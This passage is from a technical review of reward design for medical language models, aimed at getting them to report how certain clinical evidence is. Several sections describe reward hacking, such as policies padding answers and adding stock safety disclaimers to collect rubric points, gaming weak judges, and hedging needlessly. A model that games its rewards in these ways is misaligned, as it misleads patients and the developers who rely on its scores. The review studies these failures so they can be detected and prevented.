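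HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The untrained model scored 0.214. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the score rose to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain, falling to 0.277 by step 450. The run with GPT-OSS-120B as judge ended at 0.316. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, so their rubrics might have worked better with a stricter judge.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that a single weakness in the reward can leave a policy worse than it was before training. They gave a policy a bonus whenever its answers contained self-praise. After training on HealthBench, the policy scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 when trained without the bonus.

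Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their medical and science runs by type of error. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions.

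In one subtype, which accounted for 16.6% of the cases, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. This omission closely resembles a missing evidence grade. A judge making this mistake would credit "steroids reduce deaths" when the criterion was "says that steroids may reduce deaths".

On a separate set of medical answers marked by experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' verdicts about as well as the three frontier models did. Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore be the frontier models' mistakes rather than the training judge's.

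Marking every answer with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is averaged per token and is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' score, whereas the training judge's score was still at or near its highest when training ended. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. However, because the gap is measured against the rubric, it can't show whether the rubric is missing something.

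### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues next compared the untrained model with the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The same three frontier models judged pairs of answers to medical prompts. They chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it.

Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost ground.

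| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The judges' instructions probably widened the difference, because they called padding a fault and told the judges to count false claims. A longer answer can contain more false claims even if each claim is as reliable as before.

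The policy seems to have made more incorrect claims largely because it made more claims overall. On the same prompt, versions of the policy that met more of the criteria for including content also made more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with meeting those criteria (−0.01). These figures don't suggest that rewarding more content made each claim less reliable, though extra errors can still harm a patient.

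To explain the results, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria rewarding the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria rewarding the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. The first five rows below are presence criteria.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
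| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something, such as invented details | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The pass rate for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, rose the most, yet the safety rating fell slightly. A policy can learn one such sentence and add it to nearly every answer. The pass rate for specific facts, which differ from question to question, rose much less.

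The researchers argue that rubric writers can easily list what an answer should contain but can't list every way it could mislead. This is plausible, but they didn't retrain the policy on a rubric with more absence criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. Gunjal's finding that pitfall criteria made no difference seems to count against the argument, but that experiment measured success by HealthBench scores. Presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight there too, so the scores may not have reflected the damage.

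The ratings fell less on HealthBench prompts, where the overall score went from 4.64 to 4.41. The prompts themselves must have made the difference, because the policy was the same and the judges rated its answers without seeing any criteria. HealthBench's criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues note are more balanced, therefore can't explain the smaller fall.

### When easy points make up for a missed decision

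*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. An answer that misses the one decision that matters can recover the points by meeting easier criteria.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

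In one test, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's answer ran to 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One criterion requires that the referral to emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The researchers could detect the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an additional item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted sum. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. These last two changes were too small to matter, since a paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by 1.1.

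**Grouping the criteria.** The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and each group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Write q = 1 if an answer complies with a criterion and q = 0 if it doesn't. For group k, with criteria 1 to m,

sₖ = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

Wₖ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|

reward = (W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

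Failing any one criterion makes the product zero, so the group earns nothing. This reduces the value of meeting an easy criterion on its own. Suppose a group has three criteria, which the policy meets independently, and it meets two of them half the time each. Raising its success rate on the third by 10 percentage points raises its chance of earning the group's weight by only 2.5 percentage points.

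Each group also has a failure clause, a fault that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, a model sorted 32 criteria into four groups. An answer gets no credit for the group on recognising an emergency if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

However, ProRubric still adds the group scores together. The emergency group has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75% of the reward. In the editing test, deleting the key advice lowered the ProRubric score by only 2.2 points. Adding an unnecessary test, which had no penalty under the weighted sum, lowered it by 5.8 points.

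| Training method | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, and coverage rose slightly. Most of that recovery came from combining the criteria differently, since the failure clauses added only 2.3 points. Shorter answers barely helped. Gunjal's implicit aggregation, the overall score in the fifth row, did as well as ProRubric and needs no grouping. In the researchers' tests on science questions, though, ProRubric recovered more than the simpler alternatives.

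Missing criteria also matter. When the researchers added one heavily weighted criterion for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the person who asked, appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2. They treated this result separately because the new criterion resembles the physician criteria used for the test. But the result also supports Mahmoud's explanation, because they added something the rubric lacked and kept the weighted sum. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1.

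A model trained to copy RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than models trained with any of these rewards. Its coverage was about equal to ProRubric's, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's barely changed, at 65.1%. For some purposes, using a rubric to select examples to imitate may work better than using it as a reward.

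The size of the damage depends heavily on the judge. Each cell below gives appropriateness for the 4B model.

| Judge | Untrained | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (main results) | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

All three judges ranked the policies in the same order, but the loss was much smaller when the policies were scored by Doubao-lite, which comes from the same model family as the training judge. That is a reason to evaluate a policy with a judge from a different family.

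### Adding an evidence grade to such a rubric

None of these reward-hacking studies tested a criterion for evidence grades, so applying their results to such criteria is an inference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest in a side experiment, where a judge marked answers on four general criteria, including whether the answer separated supported claims from uncertainty. In medicine, the average score across the four fell by 28.9 points after training with a weighted sum. More than one criterion must have fallen to produce that drop, but the paper doesn't report the medical scores for each. For science questions, it gives enough detail to work out that the uncertainty score hardly changed.

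A criterion such as "acknowledges the limits of the evidence" rewards an answer for including a caveat, much as a criterion that asks for a safety disclaimer does. A policy could meet it by ending every answer with "evidence is limited and results may vary", even where the evidence is strong. A criterion that names the grade and the outcome is harder to meet with a stock sentence. Developers could also include questions with high-certainty evidence and penalise answers that call it uncertain.

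Under a weighted sum, easy points could also offset a wrong grade. RubricHub's medical rubrics have about 30 criteria per question. If the grade were one of 30 equally weighted criteria, getting it wrong would lower the score by 3.3 points out of 100. In the editing test, naming one more item raised the score by 7.3 points on average, more than twice as much.

The weighted sum also gives a wrong grade the same score as a missing one. In the invented steroid rubric, an answer scores 0.76 whether it omits the certainty of the evidence or calls it high when the panel rated it low. The policy therefore scores no worse by guessing a grade than by omitting it, although a false grade is worse for a patient than none.

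Grouping would increase the penalty for both mistakes. Suppose one group combines the criterion that steroids reduce deaths in severe pneumonia with the criterion that this evidence is low certainty. An answer that gets the benefit right but the grade wrong would then earn only 1.2 of the 2.9 points, or 0.41. A failure clause could cancel the group's credit if the answer presents the benefit as certain elsewhere. This would penalize the earlier example answer, which gives the correct label but still promises a lower risk of dying.

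The groups of criteria would have to stay small, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same question. If a policy states the benefit in 80% of its answers and, independently, the correct grade in 5%, the chance that at least one of 16 answers does both is 48%. Adding three unrelated criteria to the group, each met half the time, would lower the chance that any answer meets all five to about 8%. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, putting all the criteria in one group left about two thirds of the sets of answers with identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them.

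A veto like the one Geng and colleagues used for safety would penalize a wrong grade more than a missing one. If the veto deducted 1.1 points for a wrong grade, the steroid answer with the wrong grade would score −0.34, while the one without a grade would still score 0.76. Stating a grade would then raise the policy's expected score only if the grade had more than an 82% chance of being right. In Wang and Chen's test, GPT-5 gave the right label for 38.8% of Cochrane questions, so a policy with similar accuracy would learn to leave the grade out. If the veto applied only to grades that were too high, the policy would instead learn to choose low ones.

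Grouping has another weakness. The most common judging error on Mahmoud's list was to credit a criterion when the answer met only part of it, and a group is in effect one large criterion with many parts. ProRubric's judge reads a description of the whole group and returns a single verdict, so it could credit an answer that states the benefit without the grade. A developer could instead have the judge check the benefit and the grade separately, then multiply the verdicts in code. The formula already describes that calculation, but the researchers didn't test it.

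## Training experiments that reward the appraisal of evidence

Some research groups have trained models with rewards for finding, checking or using medical evidence. These rewards encode very different things, and it is hard to tell which from a label such as "faithful reasoning". *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 points for a correct answer, 1 for putting the reasoning and conclusion in the required sections, 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning, and up to 0.5 for avoiding irrelevant text. None of these points depends on evidence, so an answer that presents one poor trial as settled fact can earn all 12.

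### Rewarding better types of study

In *Med-R3*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) made the level of evidence part of the reward. They trained four small open models on about 10,500 medical questions, and the models could search papers, Wikipedia articles, books and guidelines as they reasoned. Training had three stages. The first rewarded correct answers, reasoning that resembled reference solutions, and at least three searches per question. The second rewarded correct answers and good use of evidence, and was the only stage in which the level of evidence counted. The third rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

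Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, gave each retrieved document a level e. Level 1 is a systematic review or meta-analysis, followed by randomised trials, cohort studies, case-control studies, and case series or reports. Level 6 is background information or expert opinion. For D documents, the score is

R = [(7 − e₁) + (7 − e₂) + … + (7 − e_D)] / D

A systematic review earns 6 points and an expert's opinion earns 1. The researchers averaged these scores, rescaled the average, and added it to a second score, the share of facts in the reasoning that came from retrieved documents rather than the model's memory. They then added the scores for format and correctness.

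Averaging can penalize a model for retrieving relevant evidence. A model that retrieves two systematic reviews scores 6, but if it also retrieves a case report of a rare side effect, the score drops to 4.67, even when the patient has that side effect. The six levels also don't include guidelines, so DeepSeek-V3 might classify a guideline based on a dozen trials as expert opinion, the lowest-scoring level.

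The evidence levels DeepSeek-V3 assigned to 150 documents agreed well with those of two clinical researchers (a weighted kappa of 0.74). Models reached only about 0.2 when they judged risk of bias, probably because recognising a randomised trial is easier than deciding whether its investigators ran it well. A ranking of study types can't replace GRADE because a study's type doesn't show how well it was run.

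The evidence score seemed to help models answer correctly. When the researchers removed it, the average score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 56.0% to 54.2% across nine test sets, and its HealthBench score fell from 41.0% to 37.7%. But the evidence score depends on what the model retrieves, not on what it writes, so two answers that draw on the same meta-analysis earn the same points for evidence whether they say that steroids reduce deaths or only that they may.

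Physicians also reviewed 300 wrong answers from the largest trained model. In 33% of them, the model found the right documents but misread them, for instance by treating an association as a cause. In another 14%, it ignored better evidence. For example, when asked which drug was most likely to cause low blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, it relied on a 2020 observational study and overlooked a large randomised trial from 2023. Lu and colleagues blame a preference for recent papers, but that doesn't explain this example, because the trial was more recent than the observational study.

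### Checking each step against retrieved documents

A process reward can score how a model uses a document after finding it. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score each step of an answer's reasoning. To create its training data, they gave a large language model the question, the correct answer and passages from guidelines and other medical literature, and had it mark each step as right or wrong. The 8-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict those marks from the question, the passages and the reasoning.

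Earlier methods marked a step as right if the model could reach the correct answer from it. That penalises sound early steps on hard questions, where the model may fail later for other reasons. Checking steps against documents avoids this problem.

The score for the whole answer is the lowest score of any step. If three steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the answer gets 0.30, whereas an average would give it 0.72. A model therefore can't make up for one bad step with several easy ones, as it could under the weighted sums in general medical rubrics. If the reward model marked "steroids reduce deaths" as wrong when a guideline rates the evidence low, that error would limit the score of the whole answer. However, the labels only separate right steps from wrong ones, and a labeller could easily accept the sentence because the guideline does recommend steroids in severe pneumonia.

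Yun and colleagues used the reward model to choose among up to 64 answers and to select examples for fine-tuning, rather than as a reward in reinforcement learning. Accuracy averaged 73.5% over seven tests, compared with 64.8% for the original Llama model. That gain includes the benefit of fine-tuning and of sampling many answers. An earlier medical process reward model, also used to choose among many answers, reached 71.1%, so checking against documents probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

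*MedPRMBench* tests such reward models on 6,500 questions, each with one correct chain of reasoning and one into which language models had inserted errors. Physicians reviewed the chains. The main score averages two F1 scores, one for spotting wrong steps and one for accepting correct ones. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but scored only 56.1% overall. Those two figures imply that it also rejected roughly 60% of the correct steps in the chains with errors. It could still rank answers usefully, because ranking depends on which answer scores higher, not on whether each step passes a fixed cut-off. But as a pass-or-fail check on individual steps, it would penalize much sound reasoning.

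One of the benchmark's 14 error types, an inserted overconfident claim, is the closest to overstated evidence. Med-PRM also scored 56.1% on chains with this error, but that figure covers every step in those chains, so it doesn't show whether Med-PRM detected the overconfident claim. Another type, "Evidence-Based Soundness", is less relevant than its name suggests, because the models created it by replacing a correct medical fact with a false one.

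The benchmark's developers also trained a small model on separate questions of the same kind, and it scored 86.6%. It still missed nearly half of the steps with a missing prerequisite and about a third of those with a missing safety check. Replacing some of the training examples with the same number of examples of missing safety checks raised detection of that error by 20 percentage points and false alarms on fully correct chains by 1.6 points. A developer could try the same approach with steps that state low-certainty evidence as fact, using published grades to decide which steps are wrong.

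### Checking an appraisal by rule

Both methods described above rely on a language model to judge a document or a step. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) replaces that judgment with ordinary code for one part of evidence appraisal, assessing the risk of bias in individual studies. Published tools for this task define the criteria and the rules for turning answers into a verdict, so a program can check a model's intermediate steps during training.

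Suppose that, under the rules, a trial is at high risk of bias if staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get. If a model reports this flaw but rates the trial "low risk", the program can withhold the reward for that step without consulting a judge. A judge might accept the contradictory answer because the explanation reads well.

The trained models' verdicts followed much more consistently from their own steps. Their F1 was up to 20% higher than that of the best existing models and 6.5% higher than that of models rewarded only for the final verdict. The second comparison is more useful here because it isolates the benefit of rewarding the steps.

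Of these experiments, this one comes closest to training a model on a formal appraisal standard. However, it covers only one of GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down, and the model judges studies rather than advising patients. Code can check whether a verdict follows from the stated facts, but someone still has to establish those facts. Experienced reviewers often disagree about risk of bias, so a reward that relies on their labels will reproduce some of their mistakes.

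Code could check the mechanical steps of a GRADE assessment in the same way, but not the overall judgement about how many levels to lower the certainty rating.

### FaithMed's five stages

The reward in *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows the five stages in textbooks of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the reasoning and the decision.

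The researchers worked with clinicians to write 26 criteria. A judge model then applied each criterion to 300 sample solutions written by a stronger model. Software merged criteria whose results had a correlation above 0.70, rewrote those that were inapplicable in more than 80% of cases, and deleted those that the solutions met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits.

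| Stage | What its three criteria check |
|---|---|
| Ask | Restates the clinical question; picks out the patient details that decide the answer; narrows the question before searching |
| Acquire | Searches to fill a named gap; builds on earlier searches; keeps the key details in the query |
| Appraise | Reports cited passages accurately; points out conflicts between them; notes when they don't address the question |
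| Apply | Checks that the evidence fits the patient; cites evidence to rule out other answers; relies on the most direct or authoritative source |
| Assess | Expresses uncertainty; reconsiders a tempting wrong answer; names a trade-off |

Two of these criteria loosely match GRADE's reasons for rating down evidence. The one on noticing conflicts matches inconsistency, and the one on checking the fit with the patient matches indirectness. None of the 15 criteria covers risk of bias, imprecision or publication bias, so a model could meet them all without noticing that the trials were small and badly run.

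The pruning rule could also delete the criterion that matters most for evidence grades. If fewer than 5% of the sample solutions stated the certainty of evidence, the software would discard a criterion that checks for it as uninformative. But developers often want to teach rare behaviour. If a policy states the certainty in 5% of its answers, then with eight attempts per question, about a third of questions will have at least one answer that states it, which is enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

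#### How the reward reaches each step

In each turn, the policy writes its reasoning, then either searches or gives its final answer. The judge applies only the criteria that suit the turn: Ask on the first turn, Acquire on any search, Appraise and Apply once passages have been retrieved, and Assess on the final answer.

Write J = 1 if a step meets a criterion and J = 0 if it doesn't. Let μ be the share of comparable steps that meet it, where comparable steps come from other attempts at the same question and follow similar retrieved text. The reward for the step adds up the differences over all criteria that apply:

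r = (J₁ − μ₁) + (J₂ − μ₂) + … + (Jₘ − μₘ)

(An appendix describes an average instead of a sum.) Subtracting μ keeps a step from scoring well merely because easy criteria happened to apply to it. The process advantage then compares the step with its group, much as GRPO compares whole answers:

Aᵖ = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The final advantage combines this with Aᵒ, the ordinary GRPO advantage for whether the attempt reached the correct answer:

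A = Aᵒ + 0.05 × Aᵖ

In an invented example, four comparable final answers differ on only one criterion, expressing uncertainty, which one answer meets. Here μ is 0.25, so that answer gets a reward of 0.75 and the others each get −0.25. Its process advantage is +1.73, which adds +0.087 to its final advantage. The others each have a process advantage of −0.58, which adds −0.029.

Correctness counts for far more than the quality of the appraisal. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, Aᵒ is +0.58 for those six and −1.73 for the other two. An attempt that ends in the wrong answer therefore becomes less likely, even if its appraisal is excellent. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, Aᵒ is zero and the appraisal criteria alone determine what the policy learns.

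#### What improved

The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and measured their average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions. All the models in this table could search for evidence.

| Reward used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Correct answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Correct answers, plus one appraisal score per attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
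| Correct answers, plus an appraisal score per step (FaithMed) | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Scoring each step raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points over rewarding correct answers alone. A single appraisal score for the whole attempt barely helped. Zhang and colleagues explain that with a single score, the reward for an early search depends on what happens later, such as a careless reading of the results. The same problem would arise if a developer scored an evidence grade only for the whole answer.

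The gain for the 4B model is uneven. Accuracy on medical calculations rose from 39.0% to 56.5%, which accounts for more than half of the model's average improvement, but better calculation has little to do with judging the strength of evidence. Across the other six sets the average gain was about 2.5 points, and on one of them, a collection of health questions, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. When the researchers first trained the two models to imitate a stronger model's solutions, the advantage over outcome-only training was smaller, at 1.1 and 2.1 points.

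The scores for the five stages are more directly relevant to appraisal. This table shows the percentage scores for the 4B model and for DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model that wrote the sample solutions. The last column shows how often two judge models agreed on the trained model's reasoning.

| Stage | 4B before training | 4B after FaithMed | DeepSeek-R1 | Kappa between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
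| Ask | 87.0 | 90.4 | 94.7 | 0.62 |
| Acquire | 30.2 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 0.41 |
| Appraise | 26.1 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 0.58 |
| Apply | 23.3 | 41.4 | 46.2 | 0.54 |
| Assess | 9.0 | 19.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 |

After training, the small model matched DeepSeek-R1 on appraisal. Its score on assessment, the stage that includes uncertainty, more than doubled but stayed very low, and DeepSeek-R1 scored even lower.

Some of the rise in appraisal came from rewarding other criteria. In a separate test with the 1.7B model, the full reward raised the appraisal score from 23.5 to 44.9. When the reward left out the three Appraise criteria, the score still reached about 35.5, perhaps because a model that searches better has more relevant passages to report.

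The first judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also supplied the training reward. Its scores match the published results, so the policy was probably evaluated by the same judge it was optimised for. The second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the trained model similar average scores (0.44 for appraisal and 0.21 for assessment), which is somewhat reassuring. But the two judges come from the same model family and may share biases, and their agreement doesn't show that physicians would agree with either.

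### A criterion that only rewards hedging

The wording of FaithMed's uncertainty criterion matters for adapting it to evidence grades. An answer passes if it includes at least one explicit hedge whenever the evidence is weak, and fails if "no explicit uncertainty/calibration pattern appears". The wording includes no penalty for hedging when the evidence is strong.

Many good trials support the benefit of inhaled steroids for asthma, the example used earlier. Suppose one answer is "Limited data suggest that inhaled steroids may help" and three others are "Inhaled steroids help." Only the first contains a hedge, so a judge who applied the failing condition literally would pass it and fail the other three. As in the invented example above, one answer in four would pass, so the misleading answer would gain 0.087 and the accurate ones would each lose 0.029. If all four had chosen the right treatment,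 nothing else in the reward would offset this, and the policy would learn to understate good evidence.

This interpretation comes from reading the criterion's text, not from measurement. A sensible judge might reject the hedge because the criterion's description also mentions "appropriate uncertainty". A judge might also pass all four answers because the requirement applies only to weak evidence. Either way, the answers would no longer differ on this criterion, so the policy would learn nothing from it about strong evidence.

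The published scores suggest that training did not lead to blanket hedging. Uncertainty is one of the three Assess criteria, so if every answer had earned credit for a hedge, the Assess score would have been at least 33. It was 19.1. The small weight of 0.05 and the short training run may have limited hedging. Increasing the weight to get better statements about evidence would also strengthen any incentive to hedge needlessly.

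The criterion has two other limits. A hedge in the model's private reasoning can satisfy it, though a patient may never see that reasoning. One of its examples also concerns passages that fail to confirm a fact, which a poor search can cause even when the evidence is excellent.

A two-sided version would also fail an answer that hedges when the evidence is strong, but the developer would have to supply a reference grade with each question.

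### Labelling the evidence when the model answers

Developers could also leave the reward alone and control the evidence that a finished model receives. *Med-R²*, the retrieval system with a nine-level ladder described at the start, takes this approach. It ranks each document by

score = h × g × (1 + αu)

Here h is the number of points for the evidence level, from 9 for the most credible to 1 for the least. The term g measures how well the type of document suits the type of question, u measures how much the document helps a small model produce the answer, and α sets the weight of u. Because the terms multiply, a document at the lowest level needs nine times the combined score for fit and usefulness to match one at the highest.

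The paper's abstract reports improvements of 13% over ordinary retrieval and 5% over fine-tuning, while its introduction reports 15% and 3%. These gains come from the whole system, which also rewrites questions and searches repeatedly, so they don't isolate the effect of the evidence levels.

Labels attached at answer time are easy to keep current, since a developer can update one database entry the day a panel changes a grade. They also work with any model, including commercial ones that outsiders can't retrain.

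A model may not use the evidence grades it is given. *Med-R²* uses the level of evidence to choose documents, but its ranking doesn't require the final answer to mention that level. A developer could print the panel's grade beside each passage, but Polzak and colleagues found that models drew overly definite conclusions even after grading the studies themselves. Models may be more likely to use a published grade than one they have just written, but that needs testing.

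Rewarding the policy for reporting a supplied grade, as suggested earlier, could address this weakness. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the reward, researchers could compare four versions of one model, with labels, the reward, both or neither. Questions whose grades changed after the model's training would be the most informative, because a policy that had only memorised grades would give the old ones, while one that had learned to report labels would give the new ones.

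### No reward based on published grades

None of these projects trained a model against grades published by a guideline body. Med-R3, Med-PRM and FaithMed used a language model to judge evidence, and Pronesti and colleagues relied on the rules of risk-of-bias assessment.

However, the policies in Med-R3 and FaithMed could have retrieved some evidence grades during training. Both search collections include clinical guidelines that researchers had assembled to train an earlier medical model, Meditron, and guidelines often print a grade beside each recommendation. Neither reward gave points for reporting a grade.

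The first criterion in FaithMed's Appraise stage requires an answer to preserve the direction of whatever relationship a cited passage describes, such as a cause or an association. A developer could extend this criterion to certainty by requiring that, if a cited guideline grades the evidence for an outcome, the answer convey that grade for the same outcome. The judge would have the passage, so it wouldn't need to appraise any trials.

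The extended criterion would apply only when the search finds a graded guideline. A policy that often failed the criterion could therefore improve its score by citing documents without grades, so a developer would also need to reward searches that find a graded guideline when one exists.
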